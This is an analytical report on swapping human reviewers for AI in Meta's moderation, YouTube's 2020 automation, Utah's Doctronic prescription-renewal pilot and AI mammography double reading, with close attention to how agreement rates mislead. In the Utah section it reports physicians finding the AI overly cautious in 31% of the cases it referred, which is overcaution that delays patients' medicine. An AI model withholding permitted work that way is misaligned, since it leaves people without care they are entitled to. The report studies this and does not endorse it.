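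A count of suspended accounts gives the employees' claims some support. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times as many per month. But the group can count only the takedowns it hears about, and it may be hearing about more of them because it has become better known. Some of the accounts may also have broken the rules, and the count does not separate AI decisions from human ones. Meta denies that politics affects its enforcement.

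Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts overall precision at the end of June 2026 at around 91% on Facebook, little changed since the previous autumn, and 92% on Instagram, an improvement. Meta also credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook. The precision figures make it unlikely that AI was wrongly removing posts at a much higher rate everywhere, but there could still be serious problems in particular languages. The figures also cover only the first half of the year, before some of the cuts would have taken full effect.

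### Cheaper, and kinder to moderators

People familiar with Meta's plans told the Financial Times that the company mainly wanted to save money to help pay for its large investments in AI. They expected the plans to save billions of dollars a year. Meta denied this and said it was acting to improve quality.

Meta announced in December 2025 that it would need less human review. The 13% figure cannot have caused that original decision, because it comes from tests Meta ran from March 2026 onwards. But Meta already had favourable results in some policy areas by May 2025, and those could have caused it.

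Meta was also cutting staff whose accuracy nobody was comparing with a machine's. According to TechSpot, it cut its workforce by 10% in May 2026, and internal plans for a broader reorganisation around AI would have shrunk some teams by as much as 60%. Meta dropped the wider layoffs after employees resisted and the reorganisation ran into technical problems. Given these plans, Meta would probably have looked for savings in moderation even if its reviewers had done well in every test.

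The claimed savings of billions look high compared with moderators' wages in 2019. At Phoenix rates, Facebook's 15,000 moderators would have earned about $430 million a year in total, and many worked in countries where wages were lower. Contractors charge more than they pay their staff, and Meta's plans also cover the review of advertisements, so the total bill is higher. Even so, either the operation has grown a great deal since 2019 or the estimate includes savings from elsewhere.

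A company can save money and reduce mistakes at the same time, and Meta's exit criterion is stricter than cost-cutting alone would require. A company interested only in money would replace reviewers with an AI that was equally good or slightly worse. The financial incentive is more likely to affect how Meta applies its criterion. When a favourable test result is worth billions, the people running the test have a reason to choose an easy reference standard and to stop testing once they get the result they want. Giving outsiders access to the tests would help prevent this.

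Automation also spares people from some terrible work. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that 140 former moderators at one contractor were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. A moderator may have to watch a violent video to the end to find exactly where it breaks a rule. Meta lets reviewers blur images and remove the colour, although a recent Australian study cast doubt on how much this helps.

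This is a good reason to give graphic material to AI even if the AI is no more accurate than a person, but a much weaker reason to automate decisions about satire or political insults. Repetitive reviews of graphic content are among the tasks Meta wants to hand over. Some people will still have to look at the worst material, because Meta needs them to label examples, check the AI and decide hard cases.

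The moderators may not see losing their jobs as protection. RMIT mentions 720 workers in Dublin whose jobs were at risk at a contractor that does content moderation and AI training. An employer that cares about its reviewers' health could move them to safer work or pay for their treatment.

### The Oversight Board's position

Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions and advise it on policy. The Board's four co-chairs responded to the March announcement within about a week. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcome the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and better moderation in languages that Meta has served poorly. They also want to spare reviewers the most harmful content.

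They worry that AI still handles sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly, and may not keep up with a fast-moving crisis. They are also uneasy about using language models to decide, in effect, what people may say without putting human rights at the centre. They ask Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, and to regularly audit the models' actual decisions.

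The co-chairs argue that moderation needs independent oversight whether people or machines do it, and they offer to provide that oversight. They do not ask Meta to keep a particular number of human reviewers. Their position makes sense because outsiders could check Cognizant's accuracy scores no more easily than they can check the AI's. But overseeing the whole system does little for a person whose account has vanished and who needs someone with the authority to restore it.

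Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) describes how the company, now Meta, gave an outside advisory group confidential details of how it sampled, labelled and measured violations. The group then published its findings. A similar arrangement for the AI tests could answer most questions about the reference standard without revealing anything that would help scammers.

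### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube sent most of its reviewers home at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, not because of their scores but because of the pandemic. Until then, machine learning had flagged suspicious videos and people had judged them. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos each quarter, and YouTube used their decisions to improve its systems. If it had instead scored reviewers by how often they agreed with those systems, it would have recorded millions of errors each quarter.

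With few reviewers available, YouTube let its systems remove videos without waiting for a person, knowing that this would take down more harmless videos. The alternative was to remove only what reviewers had time to check, which would have left more harmful videos up.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | about 6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
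| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos restored | about 41,000 | about 163,000 |

The number of removals comes from The Jakarta Post's *YouTube video removals soar as software enforces rules* (2020), which describes it as nearly double the previous quarter's, although YouTube's own post says more than double. The number of appeals comes from MyJoyOnline. The last row follows from YouTube's success rates. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that the number of restored videos doubled, but when appeals and their success rate both double, successful appeals roughly quadruple.

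Appeals rose only about as fast as removals, so creators were no more likely to challenge a removal than before, but they won more often. This suggests that a larger share of the removals were wrong. The 50% success rate covers only the removals that creators appealed, which were fewer than 3% of the total, so it is not the overall error rate, just as 90% was not the error rate for UnitedHealth's denials. The 163,000 restored videos were 1.4% of all those removed, and nobody reviewed most of the rest.

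Many creators had little reason to appeal. According to Axios, 42% of the removed videos had no views. YouTube had also decided not to issue strikes, its formal penalties against a creator's account, for most videos removed without human review, so creators had less to lose by letting a wrongful removal stand.

The quarter is a natural experiment, meaning that circumstances rather than researchers made the change, but YouTube lost its reviewers and loosened its threshold for removing content at the same time. In violent extremism and child safety, it deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals more than tripled. With a stricter threshold, the same systems would have made fewer wrongful removals and missed more violations. Nobody can separate the effect of losing the reviewers from the effect of loosening the threshold.

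YouTube later brought human moderators back. YouGov's *YouTube brings back human moderators* reports that Neal Mohan, then the company's chief product officer, said computers could not match people's understanding of cultural context. The reviewers had been useful because they often disagreed with the automated system, and YouTube noticed the loss within months.

Today's models may not need as much checking as YouTube's systems did in 2020. Those systems were classifiers, which sort videos into categories according to patterns in past examples, and such systems have trouble with satire and new slang. Language models handle both better, and Meta is testing them as replacements for reviewers. YouTube's classifiers also had to start making final decisions at short notice. Before that, they had flagged videos for people to judge, so a false alarm took up only a little of a reviewer's time.

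YouTube could tell that its removals had become less accurate partly because it put extra resources into reviewing appeals. Meta still allows appeals and has promised that people will make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account, but it has made no such promise for appeals over a single post. If AI decides those too, a low success rate could mean either that the removals were right or that the AI reviewing appeals makes the same mistakes as the AI that removed the posts.

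## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In Utah, physicians are checking whether an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, can safely renew prescriptions. How often they agree with it will help determine how long the checks continue. The trial scores the AI against the physicians' judgments, whereas naviHealth scored its staff against an algorithm's forecasts. A physician's objection therefore counts against the AI. But if the physicians approved everything, the perfect agreement rate would make their review look unnecessary.

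Utah's trial is the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

### What the AI does and which rules Utah waived

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms of the trial. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. It covers about 190 drugs, including birth control and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, but no controlled substances. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

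A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national record of what pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks whether the drug is working, what side effects the patient has noticed, what else they take, and whether their health has changed. It recommends renewal if it finds no problem, and passes the patient to a physician if the case is complicated or the information conflicts.

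State and federal laws normally allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah's licensing division agreed not to take action against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals, or against a physician who is named as the prescriber but never deals with the patient. It also waived some telehealth rules, including a duty to give patients access to their medical records. Patients can still sue if the AI harms them.

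### The exit criterion

Under the agreement, physicians step back in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of cases the AI passed on |

Some press accounts differ from the signed agreement. A state spokesperson told MedPage Today (2026) that physicians must review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and Medical Economics (2026) describes a similar rule, but the agreement twice refers to the first 250 patients, with no separate count for each class. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians will check only 10% of cases in Phase 2, while the agreement requires them to review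 every decision in that phase. The state can amend these terms in writing, so the spokesperson may have been referring to a later change.

The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, so a limit of 250 per class would mean that physicians approved at least 2,250 renewals in advance. If the limit is only 250 patients in total, the AI could leave Phase 1 having handled many of the roughly 190 drugs once or not at all. A fault that rarely causes harm could also go unnoticed. If one patient in 200 got a dangerous renewal, there would be a 29% chance that none of the first 250 did.

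Doctronic must report how often physicians agree with its AI, but its agreement with the state sets no minimum rate. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the AI must show "consistent safety" before Phase 2 begins, but doesn't define the term. The only numerical threshold for ending Phase 1 is therefore 250 patients. Beyond that, the state decides whether to move to Phase 2, and it can cancel the pilot at any time.

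Utah and Doctronic planned the physicians' withdrawal before the pilot had produced any scores, so a good agreement rate cannot have been the original reason for it. A poor rate could still delay the withdrawal.

In a later pilot of Legion Health's AI, which renews psychiatric medication such as antidepressants, the state did make agreement an explicit condition for reducing physician review. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before the company can move to checking random samples.

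For the AI to score above 98% on 250 requests, physicians can disagree with it on at most four. If physicians would object to 3% of its decisions in the long run, it would still have about a 13% chance of passing. Reviewers could also fail a flawless AI by wrongly objecting to five decisions, or pass a dangerous one by approving everything without looking. A strict target like this protects patients better than no target, but only if the reviewers are careful and their objections are sound.

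### The claim of 99.2% agreement

In its proposal to the state, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care video or phone consultations in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. A language model and human experts judged whether the plans matched. The company's two founders co-wrote the study.

The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 405 of 500 cases (81%), but their treatment plans matched in 496. In at least 91 of the 95 cases where the diagnoses differed, the plans therefore still counted as matching. This can be reasonable, since a doctor might recommend rest and fluids for either of two viruses, but it makes a matching plan a lenient test. The AI may also have been right in some of the cases where the diagnoses differed, since experts who reviewed them judged its performance superior in 36.1%.

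Urgent care is also a different task from renewing prescriptions. An urgent-care clinician usually has to work out what is causing a new problem, while a clinician renewing a prescription has to notice when a drug no longer suits the patient, which may show up in a recent kidney test or a gradual fall in blood pressure. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) warns against treating the two settings as equivalent, because information about how a patient has changed over time matters most in the care of chronic disease. The memo is about access to medical records, but the same distinction applies to Doctronic's study. The 99.2% figure is some evidence that the AI can handle a medical conversation, but very little evidence that it can tell when to stop a long-term drug.

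### The first five months

Utah published results from the first five months in May 2026, which Fierce Healthcare summarises:

| AI's decision | Share of requests | Reviewing physicians' view |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal | 72% | Agreed in 91% of cases |
| Pass to a physician | 28% | Agreed in 69% of cases and found the AI overly cautious in 31% |

Combining the two rows gives an overall agreement rate of about 85%. If "overly cautious" means that the physician would have renewed the prescription, an AI that approved every request would have agreed with the physicians 74% of the time. Doctronic's AI did better, but by much less than the 91% figure suggests.

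The physicians worked for Doctronic and reviewed decisions the AI had already made, so automation bias could have raised their agreement. But they did not approve everything, and asked for more information in the other 9% of recommended renewals.

Some evidence also suggests that the disagreements were not very dangerous. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had used a published scale to rate the cases in which physicians disagreed with the AI, and put none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Those ratings are more useful than the agreement rate because they distinguish trivial differences from dangerous ones, but Doctronic was rating its own product.

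### The second physician

The agreement rate for recommended renewals rises from 91% to 97% if approval from either of two physicians counts as agreement. However, according to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned.

Suppose the AI recommends 1,000 renewals. The first physician approves 910 and questions 90. A second physician reviews those 90 and approves 60, which raises the approval rate from 91% to 97%. Nobody reviews the other 910 again to check whether the first physician approved some too readily, so the second review can raise the rate but never lower it. A second physician who decided by tossing a coin would have raised it to 95.5% on average.

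Now suppose that a second physician had also read the 910 and questioned 5% of them. The 5% is hypothetical, since the published results contain no such figure. The same 1,000 renewals would then give three different rates:

| What counts as agreement with the AI | Rate |
|---|---|
| The first physician approves | 91% |
| Either physician approves | 97% |
| Both physicians approve | about 86% |

Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests call this problem discrepant analysis bias. In discrepant analysis, they compare a new test with an imperfect older one, use a third test to settle only the cases where the two disagree, and then recalculate the new test's accuracy. This corrects some errors that made the new test look bad but none that made it look good, such as cases where both tests were wrong. In its guidance on diagnostic tests, the FDA advises against calculating accuracy or agreement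 from results altered this way. Breast screening programmes avoid this particular bias when two readers each read every mammogram.

If the first physicians had objected at random, the second physicians would probably have approved about 91% of the disputed renewals, the same share the first physicians approved overall. They approved only about two thirds, which suggests that the objections picked out cases more doubtful than average. However, a second physician who knew about a colleague's objection may have read the case more critically.

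The objections also concerned missing information. The second physician judged whether renewal was appropriate given what the AI had gathered, so both physicians could lack the fact needed to decide. Obtaining that fact each time and recording how often it changed the decision would be more informative. A physician who asks for a recent blood test and finds a problem has caught an error, even if a colleague would have renewed the prescription without asking.

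For about 3% of the renewals the AI recommended, neither physician approved. In Phase 3, the AI would send such renewals straight to a pharmacy. If physicians then checked 5–10% of all renewals, they would see only two or three of every 30 such cases, after the AI had already issued the renewals.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, presents the results more favourably, reporting that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This could well be true. In the hypothetical example, two physicians would make the same decision about 89% of the time, close to the 91% of the time that the first physician agreed with the AI. But to know how often physicians agree with each other, the state needs two independent readings of a fair sample of all cases, not just second readings of disputed renewals. Even equal rates would not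 show that the AI is as safe as a physician, because two physicians might disagree mostly about harmless details while the AI missed something serious.

Adam Oskowitz, a physician and one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications in response to the overly cautious decisions. An objection that the AI is too strict can lead Doctronic to loosen it, while an objection that it is too lenient goes to a second physician, who may outvote the first. Both routes produce more approvals. Loosening the AI may be justified, since needless caution delays people's medicine, but the company should check objections that the AI is too strict just as carefully before acting on them.

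### The licensing board and the physicians' groups

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter on April 20, 2026, recommending that the state immediately suspend the pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The signers argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who keep renewing without one may spend months or years on treatment that no longer suits them.

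The state refused the next day. Its officials said the programme was already operating safely because medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and a physician was still approving every renewal. This is a good defence of Phase 1 but not of the later phases, in which physicians no longer approve renewals in advance. The officials offered to share data with the board, including how often physicians agreed with the AI and how often cases reached a physician.

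Alan Smith, who chairs the board but was speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that its members had in effect been told they had no say. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), which carries the AP story, also reports that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. The state has since set up a working group with the board, according to Fierce Healthcare.

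Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had already raised concerns about particular drugs on Doctronic's list. In response, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy recommended in its May memo that flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, be removed and that people on certain blood thinners be asked extra questions and see a physician regularly. No agreement rate had prompted these recommendations. A group of 250 patients might not have included anyone taking flecainide, so the AI could have scored 100% without anyone noticing the risk. The board members noticed it because they were asking whether the drug belonged on the list.

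The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the board in June that agreement rates alone do not show that the AI is safe to use independently. It wanted evidence on whether the AI misses significant problems, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or serves some groups of patients worse than others. It asked the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent researchers had validated them. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, objected more broadly, telling Fortune (2026) that medicine also requires judgement, context and accountability.

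In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026), a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, criticises letting companies choose their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them and study performance after launch. Bressman would rather have AI systems earn a licence by meeting common standards. Licensing would stop each company from choosing what counts as good enough, but someone would still have to decide what an AI must demonstrate, and if they chose another agreement target, it would have the same weaknesses.

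Independent evaluation is easier to arrange. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted that nobody had planned an independent evaluation. Utah has since started one. If its reviewers read a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's decision, they could measure how often the AI misses a problem and how often two physicians disagree, without relying on Doctronic's staff.

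### The case for access

Supporters of the pilot compare the AI with the care people receive now, which may be none. According to the state's memo, about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets can be harmed during that wait, however careful the physician is. Researchers have linked failure to take prescribed medicine to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Only some of these people stop taking their medicine because they cannot get a renewal, so the AI could prevent at most a fraction of the deaths.

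The usual process is often less careful than the board's letter implies. The memo describes clinics where the clinician on duty works through a queue of renewals with little individual review. Utah's pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill, usually for 30 days, without contacting the prescriber. An AI that asks every patient about side effects and drug interactions may check more than a rushed clinician does. Doctronic's founders argue that "the status quo is the biggest risk", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*.

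The memo concedes that these comparisons have limits, since a pharmacist may know the patient and a clinician can notice how a patient looks or behaves. Still, the office decided not to require access to a patient's full medical record, because that would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. Instead, Doctronic would have to encourage patients to share their records or book a free video visit, and note the reasons given by those who refuse.

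The office's reassurance that Doctronic's list excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory tests is only partly convincing. The same memo describes kidney tests as relevant to renewing metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes new testing requirements for several other drugs already on it. However, Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health law, considers most of the drugs low risk and is more concerned that approval for a narrow use will quickly lead to much wider ones.

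Agreement rates cannot show whether the service improves access, because they don't count the people who would otherwise have gone without medicine. To measure that benefit, Utah would have to compare how many people kept taking their drugs with and without the service. The state intends to track this, but about three months into the pilot it had no robust evidence of benefit and had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

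A physician could also review each renewal shortly after the AI issues it, as in Phase 2. The patient would get the medicine without waiting, and the physician could still correct a mistake within days. This would preserve much of the benefit to patients, but it would not save physicians time. Oskowitz told the Associated Press that he wants AI to take over enough routine work for doctors to manage thousands more patients.

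### The position in late 2026

In July 2026, ABC News reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. But Fierce Healthcare reported that seven months after launch, Doctronic was still in Phase 1, with physicians approving every renewal. Neither its 91% nor its 97% would have met Legion's first target of more than 98%, but the agreement lets the state advance Doctronic anyway. The agreement's original 12-month term, counted from the last signature, ended in late October 2026 and could be extended once, by up to a year.

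Meanwhile, the programme was growing. On October 9, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed pilots by Doctronic, Legion and two more companies, Nolla and August AI. It also reported that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on. In its slides for the licensing board, the state also asked members to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

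## Breast screening and the second reader

Utah's second physicians saw only the renewals that a colleague had questioned. In many European breast screening programmes, by contrast, two people read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and a disagreement leads to another review. European guidelines recommend this double reading because it catches more cancers, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, but several countries struggle to find enough experienced radiologists. Hospitals and researchers have begun giving part of the work to AI. They can test this change unusually well because cancers that every reader missed often come to light within a few years.

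### How disagreement finds cancers

In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference and recall the woman for more tests if they still find it suspicious. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* that about 12% of 461,818 mammograms went to such a conference and that radiologists recalled 4.2% of the women. In Britain, a third expert or a panel arbitrates disagreements between readers.

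*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* covers 487,118 screenings in Norway, which also uses independent double reading and consensus. It separates the women whom both readers had marked as suspicious from those whom only one had:

| Readers who were suspicious | Women recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalls that found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
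| Both | 10,970 | 2,327 | 21% |
| Only one | 8,810 | 697 | 8% |

When only one reader suspected cancer, the suspicion was much less likely to be right, but these cases still accounted for 23% of the cancers found. If Norway had recalled only the women on whom both readers agreed, it would have spared 8,113 women a false alarm and missed 697 cancers.

British audits give lower shares. *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013) found that readers had disagreed on 57 of 670 cancers (8.5%) at a London programme. The second reader had spotted 69% of those 57. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) counted 5,635 arbitrations in Coventry, which led to 1,519 recalls and the detection of 128 cancers, 3.6% of all cancers in the audit. *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology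 annual scientific meeting* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) reports 815 disagreements at a unit in Northern Ireland, with 312 recalls and 40 cancers.

About one in 44 disagreements in Coventry and one in 20 in Northern Ireland therefore turned out to be cancer. Among all the Norwegian screenings, one in 161 did. Scoring readers on how often they match each other would discourage them from raising the cases most worth a second look.

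Consensus panels also miss some cancers. Of 911 Norwegian women whose cancer appeared after a screening that had not found it, a panel had reviewed 117 and decided not to recall them. These decisions were not necessarily all mistakes, because the mark that concerned a reader may not have been the cancer that appeared later. In 735 of the 911 cases, both readers had judged the mammogram normal, so they agreed perfectly even though the woman had cancer or soon would.

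### Interval cancers

Those 911 were interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) defines an interval cancer as a primary breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

Interval cancers have a great advantage over radiologists' opinions as a reference standard because they do not depend on how anyone read the mammogram. If a radiologist and an AI miss the same tumour, both their agreement score and the number of interval cancers go up.

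A Norwegian comparison of two versions of an AI product that scores mammograms from 1 to 10 illustrates the difference. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. A hospital that tested the update only on cancers its radiologists had caught would have seen a clear improvement, even though the update was no better at picking out the ones they had missed.

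However, an interval cancer is not always a reader's error, because some tumours grow quickly after a clear mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the original mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found visible signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and nothing abnormal in the other 82. Scoring one radiologist by a raw count of interval cancers would therefore be unfair. The count works much better for comparing two large, randomly formed groups, since both should contain about the same number of cancers that nobody could have seen.

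### AI as one of the two readers

ScreenTrustCAD, a study at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, tested whether AI could replace the second reader. Two radiologists and the AI each read mammograms from 55,581 women, taken between April 2021 and June 2022 (Hall, 2023). This let the researchers compare what two radiologists, one radiologist plus AI, AI alone, and all three together would have found in the same women.

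Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and led to 4% fewer recalls. According to the trade news site MedTech Dive, Lunit, which makes the AI, helped fund the study, and the researchers recommended introducing the AI in a controlled way and monitoring its performance.

The hospital replaced one of its two readers with the AI in mid-2023 and was the first in the world to do so, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* reports that the hospital then found more cancers and recalled fewer women, although the AI flagged more mammograms for discussion. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed at the same time.

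Radiologists at the consensus discussions seem to have taken the AI's flags less seriously than a colleague's. A later analysis of ScreenTrustCAD, summarised in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, concluded that doctors may be recalling too few of the women the AI flags. Dratsch's radiologists, by contrast, trusted a supposed AI too much and copied its wrong grades. In Stockholm the AI was the dissenting reader, and its flags may have prevented less harm than they could have because people overruled them.

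### AI as the judge of who needs two readers

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is the strongest study so far because it assigned women at random. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

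Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. Double reading takes 200 readings for every 100 women. A 44% cut leaves about 112, so roughly one woman in eight still had two readers.

The final results appeared in January 2026. Apart from the detection rates, which come from the position paper, these are the figures that Gommers and colleagues report:

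| | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided beforehand that AI support would count as "non-inferior" if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The estimate was 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI support narrowly passed because the top of that range was below 20%. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI support reduces later diagnoses by 12%, which is more than the trial established. Interval cancers occurred in 82 women with AI support and 93 without, a difference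 that could easily be chance.

A 20% margin is also looser than it sounds. If the Swiss proportions held in Sweden, only about three in ten interval cancers were visible at screening, and the rest would occur whoever read the mammograms. An 18% rise in the total would then mean that readers had missed over 50% more visible cancers. That rise is the pessimistic end of the range, and the best estimate is a fall in interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48).

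*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists recalled 2.2% of women in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The false-positive rate was the same in both groups, at 1.5%.

### AI as a prompt after the radiologist's own reading

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, kept two radiologists for every mammogram. It ran at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The 119 participating radiologists could choose for each case whether to use software from the company Vara, which employed some of the researchers.

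The software tagged more than half of all mammograms as normal before anyone read them. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, which showed nothing while the radiologist read the images. If the radiologist judged such a mammogram to be clear, the software showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. A prompt at that stage cannot influence the first reading, which limits automation bias.

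After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same number of women. The adjustment matters because the radiologists' choices had skewed the groups. Some used Vara's viewer for the mammograms tagged normal, then switched to their usual software, which had better zoom, for the difficult ones. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. They ran several checks on the new method, but it cannot give the same assurance as random assignment.

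PRAIM is unusually informative about what happens when radiologists and the AI disagree. The safety net alerted radiologists 2,233 times. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and revealed 204 cancers they would otherwise have missed. They rejected the other 1,156, and only follow-up will show how often they were right.

Radiologists also overrode the software in the other direction. Of the 154,891 mammograms the AI had tagged normal, they sent 8,032 to consensus, recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers. At the average of 39 seconds each, reading all 154,891 once takes about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours of a radiologist's time per cancer found. The recalls were also a burden, since 99% of them found no cancer.

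A screening programme could reasonably decide that those hours would save more lives elsewhere. But careful reading might find more than the 20 cancers. In the comparison group, where neither radiologist submitted a report through Vara's viewer, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the AI had classed as normal. That is 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 in the AI group. The tag may have made radiologists less attentive, and they spent 16 seconds or less on half of the tagged mammograms. The numbers are small, though, and radiologists may have switched viewers when something looked odd, which would also have moved cancers into the comparison group. Even if the tag did lead radiologists to miss 16 cancers, as these rates imply, the safety net found more than 12 times as many.

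### How much human reading remained

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, and two did in PRAIM and ScreenTrustCAD. Even the "AI alone" result in ScreenTrustCAD was calculated for women whose mammograms two radiologists had also read. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) accurately describes the AI in MASAI as reducing radiologists' workload without replacing them.

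Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. They call this scenario fictitious. It assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms just as they did in the study, though working without the easy cases might make them more suspicious or more tired.

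One clinical trial of 31,301 women tested partial automation. The AI cleared low-risk mammograms without a radiologist, which cut the reading workload by 63.6%. But the researchers ran ordinary double reading in parallel, so two people still looked at the women's images.

The evidence supports dropping the second human reading for most women if the programme uses a tested AI and then counts interval cancers, but it doesn't yet support dropping the first reading.

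### Harmless cancers

Screening can lead to overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms. Women with these cancers go through surgery or radiotherapy for nothing. Researchers worry particularly about overdiagnosis of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that sometimes become invasive. In PRAIM, AI raised the DCIS rate from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rate of invasive cancer went from 4.8 to 5.2, which was not a statistically significant difference. More than half of the extra cancers were therefore DCIS, the kind most likely to be harmless.

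Eisemann and colleagues reply that some of these would have become invasive and been found later. According to the European position paper, most of the extra cancers found in MASAI were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. This is encouraging, but a small invasive cancer can also grow too slowly to cause harm.

In MASAI, AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years. They might have been found at the next screening, in which case finding them earlier may have helped, or they might never have surfaced.

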